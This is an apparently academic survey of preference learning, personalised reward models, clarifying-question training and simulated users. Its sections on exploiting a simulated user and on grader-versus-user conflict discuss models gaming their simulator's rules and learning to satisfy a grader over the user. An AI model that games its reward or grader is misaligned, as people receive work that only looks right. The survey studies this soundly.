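With more than two possible answers, the default may not be the majority's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when raters compare randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each answer beats the others. Suppose the 60% prefer brief to detailed to rambling answers, while the 40% prefer detailed to rambling to brief ones. The brief answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The detailed answer wins 40% against the brief one and 100% against the rambling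 one, an average of 70%, so it gets the higher score and becomes the default. Without the rambling answer, which nobody ranks first, the brief one would score higher.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to leave the information out, even though the few who need it lose far more than the rest gain. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

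### Detecting that raters disagreed

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and its loss when a rater prefers *a* to *b* is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range signals that something missing from the data affects how people value the response.

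"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" tests its method, DPL, on a dataset in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness choices, and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness choices. On the combined data, this fell to 53%, so DPL detected the conflict without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed.

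DPL estimates a range of scores for each response, so developers can act cautiously by using a score near the bottom of that range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on pairs of safe and harmful responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for DPL with the low scores. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 68.2% for the ordinary model and 66.2% for this version of DPL.

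DPL assigns a response the same range of scores regardless of who is asking. It can show that people disagree about whether answers should be brief or detailed, but not which kind a particular user wants.

### Recording who made each choice

Variational preference learning (VPL) does try to work this out. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, needed only one addition to ordinary preference data, a record of which choices came from the same person. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a user's earlier choices *C* and produces a probability distribution *q* over a short numerical description *z* of that user. The reward model then scores responses using *z*. Training maximises

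$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(a,z)-r(b,z)\big)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the description predicts another choice by the same user, here *a* over *b*. The second term keeps the description close to a shared prior *p*(*z*), so that the encoder doesn't overfit to a few choices.

A user's earlier choices can help a model infer which answer that user wants when the training data alone doesn't settle it. In the example of brief and detailed answers, if each user's choices match their preference 90% of the time, one earlier choice of a detailed answer raises the probability that the user wants detail from 40% to 86%.

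To test VPL, Poddar and colleagues built artificial users from a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. One type of user always preferred the more helpful response, and another always preferred the more honest one. They kept only pairs on which the two types disagreed, so an ordinary reward model could do no better than guess. With GPT-2 as the language model, the ordinary reward model predicted 49.8% of choices correctly and VPL predicted 74.8%. With four types of user, the ordinary model predicted 53.5% correctly and VPL 61.5%.

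VPL still did better than the ordinary model when 25% of the earlier choices it was given at test time were reversed. With 50% reversed, the choices carry no information, and VPL did only as well as the ordinary model. VPL had therefore been relying on what users chose, and not just on the questions in their histories.

VPL can also use the encoder's uncertainty to choose which questions users get. In a simulated control task, it performed as well with the comparisons that would reveal most about *z* as it did with twice as many chosen at random.

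### Making the context explicit

Pitis and colleagues split the problem into two steps. A model first works out the context behind a request, then judges the responses in that context. If Δ is the true difference in value between two responses, Δ̂ the model's estimate, *c* the true context and *ĉ* the inferred one, they show that

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

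The first term is the error a model makes even when it knows the context. The second is the error from inferring the wrong context, which is small if the inferred and true contexts lead to similar judgments.

To reduce the first term, they created a dataset in which every pair of responses appears twice, with contexts that reverse the preference. In one example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay covers vitamins and history if it's for a nutrition class, and sales if it's for a business competition. Each essay is preferred in one context and rejected in the other, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of essay is usually better.

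Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter reward model on this data and some ordinary preference data raised its accuracy from 74.9% to 96.2% when the context was a described scenario. On a separate dataset in which system prompts provide the context, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%.

The results on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real people's comparisons, show that inferring a person's context remains difficult. The dataset doesn't record their contexts, so GPT-4 guessed them from the prompt and the two responses. With those guesses, the fine-tuned model was slightly less accurate than the original (78.1% against 79.3%). When GPT-4 could also see which response the person had chosen, the fine-tuned model scored 90.9% and the original 85.9%. Context inferred this way partly reveals the answer, but the results suggest that the training taught the model to use a context, which helps little when the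 context is a poor guess.

A user's earlier choices can help a model predict what they will prefer. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo read some of an artificial user's choices and write a profile, which the fine-tuned model then used. Average accuracy over five users was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, and 76.2% with one based on 32. The user's true profile gave 80.3%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profiles without being fine-tuned for the task, which fits the view that models can already infer intent without such training. However, it had also labelled the choices, so it was partly recovering its own idea of what such users would like.

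### Learning to adapt to a new user

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) introduces few-shot preference optimisation, which treats each user as a separate meta-learning task. The prompt contains a few of the user's choices, and the model learns to prefer the response that the same user chose for another question. An optional stage trains the model to write a description of the user before answering.

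Real preference data with enough choices per person is scarce, so researchers generated more than a million choices by artificial users, each with a written persona. The first personas were underspecified. A persona with no stated diet might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a persona didn't determine a choice, a language model picked an option at random and added a detail to the persona that explained it. This lowered the entropy of the choices, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13. A coin toss has an entropy of 0.69. The model being trained still wasn't told what the users wanted, but their preferences were now definite enough for it to infer.

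The largest test used general questions and 1,500 personas, none of which appeared in training. A judge model compared each answer with one from the original Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Preferred to the original model's answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Showing the original model the user's choices | 63.2 |
| VPL | 67.3 |
| IPO, the preference-training method that FSPO adapts | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3 |
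| Original model given the true persona | 90.9 |

IPO's score suggests that much of FSPO's advantage over the original model comes from answers a typical user would prefer, so the ten-point gap between IPO and FSPO is a fairer estimate of what personalisation added. The last two rows show that FSPO recovered nearly all the benefit of knowing the persona from a handful of choices.

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, who made some choices and judged answers to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time and to a supervised fine-tuned model's 72.3% of the time. This is good evidence that training on artificial users can produce answers real people like. But neither comparison model was trained on preferences, so the study doesn't show how much the participants' own choices contributed. Giving FSPO another participant's choices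 would have tested that directly.

### Rating a question by what it leads to

All these methods infer what users want from choices they have already made. If a new user has made none, the model has to ask. Ordinary preference labels can discourage asking, because a rater comparing a clarifying question with a complete answer sees only that one of them answers the request. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why chatbots so often guess, and Su and Cardie also suggested this.

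Their alternative is to continue the conversation before anyone rates it. Each of *k* raters has their own reading of the request, answers the clarifying question accordingly, and sees the model's next reply. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the answer that rater *i* wanted and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* the one they finally got, the question's score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

A direct answer is scored the same way, except that everyone receives the same answer. If the scores are equal, the direct answer wins.

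Suppose ten people ask who won last year's football final, and six mean soccer while four mean American football. Naming the soccer champions answers six of them correctly, so it scores 0.6. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model then answers everyone correctly, so asking is labelled the better response. If the model would get only half the answers right after asking, asking scores 0.5 and answering directly is labelled better. When all ten mean soccer and the model knows the winner, both responses score 1, and the tie-break selects the direct answer to avoid a needless question.

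The label thus removes the penalty that single-turn rating puts on asking a clarifying question, and it counts the minority's reading as well as the majority's. It roughly measures the value of asking but gives almost no weight to the interruption, so a question that helped one person in a hundred would still beat a direct answer.

The experiments used questions from Google searches for which human annotators had recorded several acceptable answers, and language models served as the raters. Zhang and colleagues first used SFT to teach three base models to ask questions, then trained them on preferences between their own outputs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for the answers that different users expected.

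| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, future-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, SFT | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, future-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

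Future-turn labels led to clearly better questions than single-turn labels did. However, the single-turn labels came from an existing reward model trained on other data, so the two sets of labels differed in more than the number of turns.

The models also scored higher on unambiguous questions when they asked a clarifying question first. Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues think clarifying questions help models recall facts. The gain may also come from the simulation, because the simulated user knew the correct answer, and a real person asking a factual question usually doesn't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still include a hint.

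There is much less evidence that the labels taught models *when* to ask. After future-turn training, Llama 2 asked about 56% of questions, up from 12% after SFT. Its decisions matched human judgments of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. Its F1 score was 24.3, against 23.4 with random asking. It did better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly without asking (61.9% against 55.4%). This is useful, but it concerns the model's own knowledge more than the user's intent.

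### New users in real preference data

Personalised reward models have so far brought much smaller gains on real people's choices than on artificial ones. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on PRISM, a set of conversations rated by people from many backgrounds, and on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained the models on half the users, then gave them a few choices from each remaining user. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), scores responses with a weighted combination of shared reward functions, and uses meta-learning to find initial weights that can be adjusted quickly for a new user.

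The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly. The first two rows are Poddar and colleagues' results with GPT-2, and the last two are Cai and colleagues' results with a larger model, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test data | Ordinary reward model | VPL | MRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial types, disagreements only | 49.8 | 74.8 | – |
| Four artificial types, disagreements only | 53.5 | 61.5 | – |
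| PRISM, new users | 64.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Reddit summaries, new users | 67.8 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

VPL's large advantage disappears on real data. Part of the reason must be that Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which everyone agreed, whereas real people often prefer the same response. When people do disagree, their disagreement may also be inconsistent, or too subtle to detect from a few choices.

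MRM's gain is small but probably real, and it seems to come from meta-learning, which gives the weights a good starting point before they are fitted to a user's few choices. Without meta-learning, MRM's accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below that of a model that ignored individual differences.

Scale alone hasn't made frontier models reliable at judging responses for a particular user. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Newer models may do better.

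### Do models use the choices?

A personalised model could improve by picking up on something in a user's history other than their preferences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on a user's earlier choices. The prompt then describes someone with the opposite taste, so a model that had inferred the user's taste should change many of its predictions. The reward models, which had been trained with users' histories in their prompts, kept 86% of their originally correct predictions.

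The models did use the users' histories. On a dataset with two types of user, one model's training accuracy was 97.1% with the histories and 48.4% without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had previously asked. Prompting the models differently didn't help.

This is the clearest evidence in preference learning for the narrow-pattern position, because a model that reached 97% on its training data barely responded to signs of what the user wanted. But it doesn't apply equally to every method. VPL lost its advantage when half the labels were reversed, so it must have been using the labels. Wang and colleagues' own method, which stores each choice as a small update to the model's weights, was up to 5.85 points more accurate than earlier methods. Nobody appears to have run the reversal test on FSPO, which also puts the user's choices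 in the prompt and so could easily take the same shortcut.

### A catalogue of user types

Even a model that uses the choices may only be matching each user to one of the user types in its training data. Plots of VPL's descriptions show separate clusters for the artificial user types. In MRM, two shared reward functions worked about as well as any larger number. With two, only the ratio of their weights affects which response ranks higher, so MRM does little more than place each person on a single scale. FSPO's win rate on a review-writing task fell from 80.4% for the user types in its training data to 73.6% for users between those types.

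One reply is that choosing from a catalogue is still inference, and the ideal predictor in Ortega and colleagues' derivation does the same. If the catalogue is large enough, a model may also learn to handle cases outside it, as the regression experiments on task diversity showed. Types can be useful when little is known about a user. *P-GenRM* (2026) combines a user's own choices with those of similar users. For people with little history, its 8-billion-parameter model ranked responses slightly better than the far larger Qwen3-235B (average rank correlations of 0.638 and 0.619).

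A second reply is that models can combine what they learned from different types of user. FSPO achieved 73.6% for intermediate users, still well above the 59.1% the original model achieved when it saw the same choices. This shows that FSPO can handle users who fall between the known types, but not that it can handle users outside their range.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that binary choices are fundamentally insufficient for learning what unfamiliar users prefer. They prove that a one-layer transformer with simplified attention mispredicts some users even with unlimited data. The network averages a user's choices and multiplies the average by fixed weights. In one dimension, a user with preference strength θ has an average choice of tanh(θ/2), which levels off as θ grows. If the weights are right for someone with θ = 1, who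 chooses brief answers 73% of the time, they give an estimate of about 2.1 for someone with θ = 4. The network then predicts that this second person will choose brief answers 89% of the time, but the true rate is 98%.

The proof supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. If the comparisons vary enough, users with different preferences produce different average choices under the Bradley-Terry model, so a more flexible network could recover θ from choices alone. Recording how long people take to decide, as the paper proposes, could still help, since a real user makes only a few choices and quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences.

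### New topics as well as new users

Gains carry over to new questions. FSPO's 82.6% came from new users asking new questions, though the same process generated both those users and questions and its training data. Pitis and colleagues' model improved on a dataset it hadn't trained on.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) reports broader transfer, to both a new domain and a new language. Its model trained only on viewing histories from Chinese short videos, yet could use English-language histories to predict people's ratings and reviews of books, films and local venues. However, the model predicts how people will react, which isn't always what they would ask for.

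Improvement in one domain doesn't guarantee improvement in another. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), a model writes a summary of a user's preferences for other models to use. Adding RL to its training raised its score from 65.0% to 75.0% on one benchmark, but only from 74.9% to 75.8% on film preferences. Its score for matching a user's level of expertise barely changed.

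None of these studies separately tests a kind of preference that was absent from training. A suitable test would be to train a model on users who differ in how much detail, formality or technical language they want, then show it a few choices by users who differ in how cautiously they want their files handled. A model that had learned to infer preferences from choices should be able to work out from a few examples that a user always wants files archived before anything is deleted, while a model that had learned only specific writing preferences would have no such preference to draw on.

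## Whether skills learned from simulated users serve real people

Most of the clarification training described so far uses a simulated user and a judge model instead of people. A model can score well in this set-up by getting better at finding out what people want, or by learning one simulator's answering patterns and one judge's scoring criteria. Only tests with people can show which has happened, and such tests are rare. Singh and colleagues' participants preferred answers from a model trained on artificial users. Dai and colleagues' experiment also included people, but they played the assistant, and the user was still a language model.

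### Rewarding a model for what it recovers

Pranav M R and colleagues based their image-generation training on the value of a question, *V*. If *B*(*h*) is the best result the model can expect after a conversation *h*, then *V* is the expected rise in *B* once the user answers. Over a conversation of *q* questions, the intermediate results cancel, and only the first and last remain:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{q}V(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\Big]=\mathbb E\big[B(h_q)\big]-B(h_0)$$

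Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the original request. *B*(*h*<sub>0</sub>) is the same whatever the model asks, so a model that maximises its final result also maximises the total value of its questions. The researchers could therefore reward only the final description instead of scoring individual questions. This works only if the model uses the answers well when it writes the description.

The tasks were made from 479 detailed descriptions of photographs by removing between 1 and 15 details from each. The reward, called recovered utility, weighted every removed detail equally. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, asked the questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played both the user and the judge. In training, the model always asked one question per removed detail unless the user stopped first. One version trained with a patient user who answered everything, and the other with an impatient user who could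 stop after any answer.

The table shows the average percentage of removed details that each version recovered for 78 new photographs. The approximate figures are calculated from the gains that Pranav M R and colleagues report.

| Test condition | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| One question per removed detail, patient user | 27.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
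| One question per removed detail, impatient user | about 28 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| Model decides when to stop, impatient user | about 13 | 61.9 | 57.7 |

The first row shows that training with patient users didn't make the model better at guessing what a description would contain. In the second row, every version asked the same number of questions, so the 50-point gain came from asking better questions and using the answers.

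When the models could decide when to stop asking questions, they stopped too early. An average of 8.6 details had been removed, and with a patient user, the patient-trained version asked about 1.9 fewer questions than there were removed details, while the impatient-trained version asked about 4.8 fewer. Across both kinds of user, recovery was 7 to 13 points lower than when the number of questions was fixed. This is probably because training never let the model decide whether to ask another question, so no reward depended on that decision.

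Training with impatient users brought no clear benefit, even in tests with impatient users. The researchers had expected it to teach the model to ask the most valuable questions first. But all details were weighted equally, so the model had little reason to ask about the important ones first.

### The study with people

In a preregistered study, 76 people each tried to reproduce six photographs, three with the untrained model and three with the patient-trained one, for a total of 456 sessions. In each session, the person wrote a request, answered up to 15 questions, and stopped whenever they liked. An image generator then produced one picture from the assistant's final description.

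The researchers measured fidelity by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text or image, on a scale where 1 means identical. The first two rows of the table show how much closer the result came to the target than the person's first request did.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, final description to full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
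| Gain in similarity, final image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |

Training roughly doubled the gains, but they remained small, and the choice of assistant explained only about 1% of their variation. After adjustment for the photograph and the number of questions answered, the trained model's advantage was 0.034 for descriptions (95% interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for images (0.005 to 0.024). But people chose how many questions to answer after seeing what the assistant asked, so that number was partly a result of the training. The unadjusted advantages, 0.017 and 0.007, are therefore a fairer estimate of the overall effect, and they are still statistically significant.

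Sessions with the trained model were about 18% shorter because people answered fewer questions. For the same number of questions, the estimated difference in time was two seconds, with a standard error of 31 seconds. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they had communicated enough. The longer questions may also have tired them, but the study didn't measure effort or satisfaction.

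The study replaced the simulated users with real people but otherwise changed little from training. The photographs came from the same collection, and participants could look at the complete target throughout, much as the simulated user could consult the full description. Participants also earned a bonus for matching the target. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card has no such target, may change their mind, and may be happy to leave many details to the assistant.

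The assistant also asked a question at every turn until the person stopped it, so the study doesn't test whether the model learned when to ask. It does provide good evidence that questions learned from a simulator can help people with the same task.

### Did the model exploit its simulated user?

The simulated user had instructions to reveal at most one detail per answer and to refuse open-ended questions. A model could get around these rules by making a broad question sound specific. After training, more of the model's questions to people began with "What specific", as in "What specific details should be included for the buildings".

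Pranav M R and colleagues checked for exploitation by auditing 667 of the simulator's answers to the patient-trained model. Of the details the simulator revealed, the model had asked for 18% specifically and 81% by topic, such as by asking about the buildings in general. Only 1% were unprompted. The simulator refused to answer only 5% of the time, and 31% of its answers contained two or more removed details, despite its instructions.

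The researchers conclude that the model mostly recovered details by asking for them. That seems right, but the model may also have learned how broad a question this simulator would accept. Broad questions may still serve people well, since participants gave longer and less hesitant answers to them, and the final descriptions improved.

### Simulated users make the task easier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people more directly. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

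The simulators tended to give more information at once than people did, and to complain less. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A customer who gives their name, email address and order number in the first message leaves the agent little to ask about. In a small experiment, the researchers prompted GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had studied. Some features of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

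*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4–84.4% of τ-bench conversations when frontier models played the user. The paper gives 63.6% for real users, the same figure Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-5.2. If that figure comes from GPT-5.2, part of the gap reflects GPT-5.5 being a better agent rather than simulated users being easier.

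Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS, a user simulator, on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they sent each message. They then used RL to teach it 13 difficult behaviours, including changing requirements and giving incomplete answers to clarifying questions. On several tests, the 9-billion-parameter version behaved more like people than frontier models did.

The researchers trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user and tested them in eight environments, three of which were not used in training. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with each of nine unfamiliar simulators and averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. The average rose to 31.1 when a coaching model also turned the simulator's private thoughts into advice during training. These agents can handle a wider range of simulators, but the results don't show whether they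 serve people better, because every user in the tests was a language model.

### Changing only the simulated user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the choice of simulator matters to people. The researchers trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with RL, changing only the simulator and keeping the judges and scoring rules the same. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model, fine-tuned on what real users wrote to chatbots. Both simulators had a summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant couldn't see.

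The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100. The last row uses another fine-tuned simulator, trained on later conversations with different chatbots.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

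In writing tasks, 283 people used pairs of assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3 to 61.8). A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would think the two trained assistants equally good.

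Training with the role-playing simulator also raised the assistant's score by 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator, which wasn't used in its training, but didn't improve its results with people. Better results with unfamiliar simulators therefore don't guarantee better results with people. This weakens the case for MIMESIS, although Phan and colleagues trained agents for different tasks.

Using a larger model as the simulator significantly improved the assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when it role-played. On WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with the larger fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 75.0% of the time, up from 68.4%. Suh and colleagues think a larger model imitates people better after fine-tuning, but only writes more fluently when it role-plays.

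This experiment concerns conversation in general, and the benefit may have little to do with inferring intent. Participants often praised the better assistant for being organised, personal and natural. On WildBench, the choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding, where answers depend less on the user's taste. But most studies that train models to ask clarifying questions also rely on role-playing simulators, so their gains need the same test with real people.

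### When role-play did help people

A role-playing simulator can still produce an assistant that people like. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user. Like Zhang, Knox and Choi, they scored each response by simulating the turns that might follow it:

$$\text{reward}=\mathbb E\big[\text{task score}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},1)+\text{engagement}\big]$$

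The task score measures how close the final work is to a reference solution. The second term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A judge model rates engagement.

In a study, 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with a prompt that encouraged questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. They rated 56.9% of the trained model's documents between 9 and 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original. People took longest with the prompted model, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". One participant also had to repeat information to the trained model.

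These results seem to conflict with those of Suh and colleagues, who modeled their study with people on this one. The assistants differed in size and in how the reward worked, and people rated one assistant at a time in the first study but compared two side by side in the second. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the apparent conflict. Together, the studies suggest that training with role-playing simulators sometimes makes an assistant more helpful to real people, but that a high score with a simulator doesn't show whether it has.

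Wu and colleagues also trained a version only on coding conversations and tested it on Abg-CoQA, the dataset of questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, and on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 to 25 points, so the model became better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones, in addition to asking more often. This shows transfer to a new domain, but the test used a fixed dataset rather than real people.

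### Wants that appear during the work

The simulated users in the image study knew everything they wanted from the start, but people working with a coding agent often don't. They may ask for another test only after seeing one fail, or object to a change only because the agent made it too soon.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built user simulators from 89 recorded coding sessions. For each session, they noted what the user wanted, what would satisfy each want, and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped it. The simulated user can then respond to a new agent that acts differently from the original. For example, if the real user objected to an early commit (a saved change to the code), the simulated user objects only if the new agent also commits too early.

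One test of user simulators compared an agent that repeated actions the real user had objected to with an agent that avoided them. With a faithful simulator, the second agent should do better, after accounting for how many messages the user had to send. When SWE-WhatIf simulated the user, the second agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With three other simulators, it won 50.6–55.6%, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

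In about half the replays, the simulated users still asked for work that the real user had never requested. Sixteen developers read replays of their own sessions and said that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

The way a user makes requests also affected which agent looked best. Out of five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first when the opening request was detailed and third when it was brief, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third on detailed requests and first on brief ones. These rankings come from only 26 detailed and 32 brief tasks, each run once per model, so they may not be stable. If the pattern holds, a developer who tests only on detailed requests could choose the wrong model for people who explain what they want as they go. Kim and colleagues used the simulators to evaluate agents, not to train them, so it is still unknown whether training with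 these simulated users would teach better intent inference.

### What the user wants and what the grader checks

Training with a more realistic simulated user would still need a good reward, because training pushes a model towards whatever the reward measures. This helps the user only as far as what the reward measures matches their intent.

Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food. The formula for the value of a question accounts for this by measuring how much the result is worth to that user, but the training reward gives the same credit for a detail about the table as for one about the toast. The researchers also scored the models with importance weights and got the same ranking, but a language model had assigned those weights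 from the description alone, without knowing what the picture was for.

The model may therefore have learned to ask about what photo descriptions usually mention, such as the background, rather than what a particular user needs. The study with people can't test this conjecture because every participant had the same purpose, to match the photograph.

A grader and a user can disagree about whether an agent succeeded. The τ-bench reward checks whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered 70.6% of the unrewarded conversations successful and 33% of the rewarded ones unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they were about as likely to call a conversation successful whether or not the agent earned the reward. The participants may have caused some of this disagreement, since they were playing customers and could have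 accepted an outcome that broke company policy. Later audits also found faults in some of the tasks and rewards. But an agent trained on this reward would often go unrewarded for conversations that satisfied the customer.

Suh and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that training can also raise a judge's score without helping people. Judges who could see what the user wanted rated the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator 20 points higher than the untrained one, but people didn't prefer it. The simulator was at least part of the problem, because training with the same judges and scoring rules produced an assistant that people did prefer once the simulator was more realistic.

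A stronger worry is that models trained this way learn a general habit of guessing what a grader will check and put that ahead of what the user wants. The image experiment is some evidence against a simple version of this, because the patient-trained model was no better at filling in missing details when it couldn't ask. The model could still have learned to ask mainly about things a grader is likely to check. None of these studies gave a trained model a user whose wishes conflicted with the grader's criteria, so they don't show which it would follow.

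## What the evidence implies for building alignment datasets

A developer who trains a model on underspecified requests has to decide what to leave out of each request, what evidence to leave in, and which responses to reward. In the experiments so far, these decisions often mattered as much as the choice between SFT and RL. Each decision also has a drawback, usually extra computing, extra labelling or needless questions from the model.

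### Turning a clear request into a vague one

Developers usually start from a complete request, because its full text supplies the hidden specification. Pu and colleagues have a language model split the request into segments and rate each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is whether the task would fail without the segment, and guessability is whether an agent could fill it in. The best segments to remove have a high

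$$\text{priority}=\text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability})$$

For the request "In the Marketing folder, archive every draft that a later version has replaced," the rule for choosing drafts might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which gives it the highest priority. If only one folder contains drafts, the folder's name has a guessability of 1 and a priority of 0.

The method can then delete the segment, blur it or replace it with a generic phrase. Deleting the rule leaves "archive every draft", which is a clear but different request. Blurring it gives "archive the old drafts", and a generic phrase gives "archive the appropriate drafts". Pu and colleagues found that blurring can be especially hard on agents, because a phrase like "the file" can lead them to a confident wrong assumption, while a gap is easier to notice. Using all three edits should also make it harder for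 a model to rely on one kind of wording as a surface cue.

Removing two details instead of one made asking clarifying questions more valuable. On a set of tool-use tasks, being able to question a simulated user raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 13.2 points when one detail was missing and by 41.9 when two were. The gain also grew for the other four models, though only slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But each extra deletion also makes it more likely that the remaining prompt clearly describes a different task.

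Pu and colleagues' check for this, which compares the end states of several agent runs, can discard useful training examples. Suppose every agent takes "old" to mean "unopened for a year". All the runs then reach the same wrong end state, which is still a reasonable way to complete the request as written. The check would discard the request as a new task, although it is a good example of a vague request that agents interpret using a shared default. A developer could keep such cases by having people judge whether the request has another sensible reading.

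The check also takes a lot of compute. Pu and colleagues generated 666 candidates from the tool-use tasks alone, and testing each one three times would take about 2,000 agent runs.

### One request from start to finish

To turn the archiving request into training data, a developer has to fill the folder with files that would be archived under one reading of the request but not another. The folder needs at least one replaced draft that somebody opened yesterday and one current draft that nobody has opened for a year. Otherwise a model could succeed without knowing which reading the user meant. The hidden answer is the list of files that should end up in the archive, and a program can check the model's result against it.

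| Version | What the model sees | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full specification | "In the Marketing folder, archive every draft that a later version has replaced." | Archive the replaced drafts |
| Vague, with evidence | "Archive the old drafts in Marketing", after a complaint about opening the wrong version | Archive the replaced drafts |
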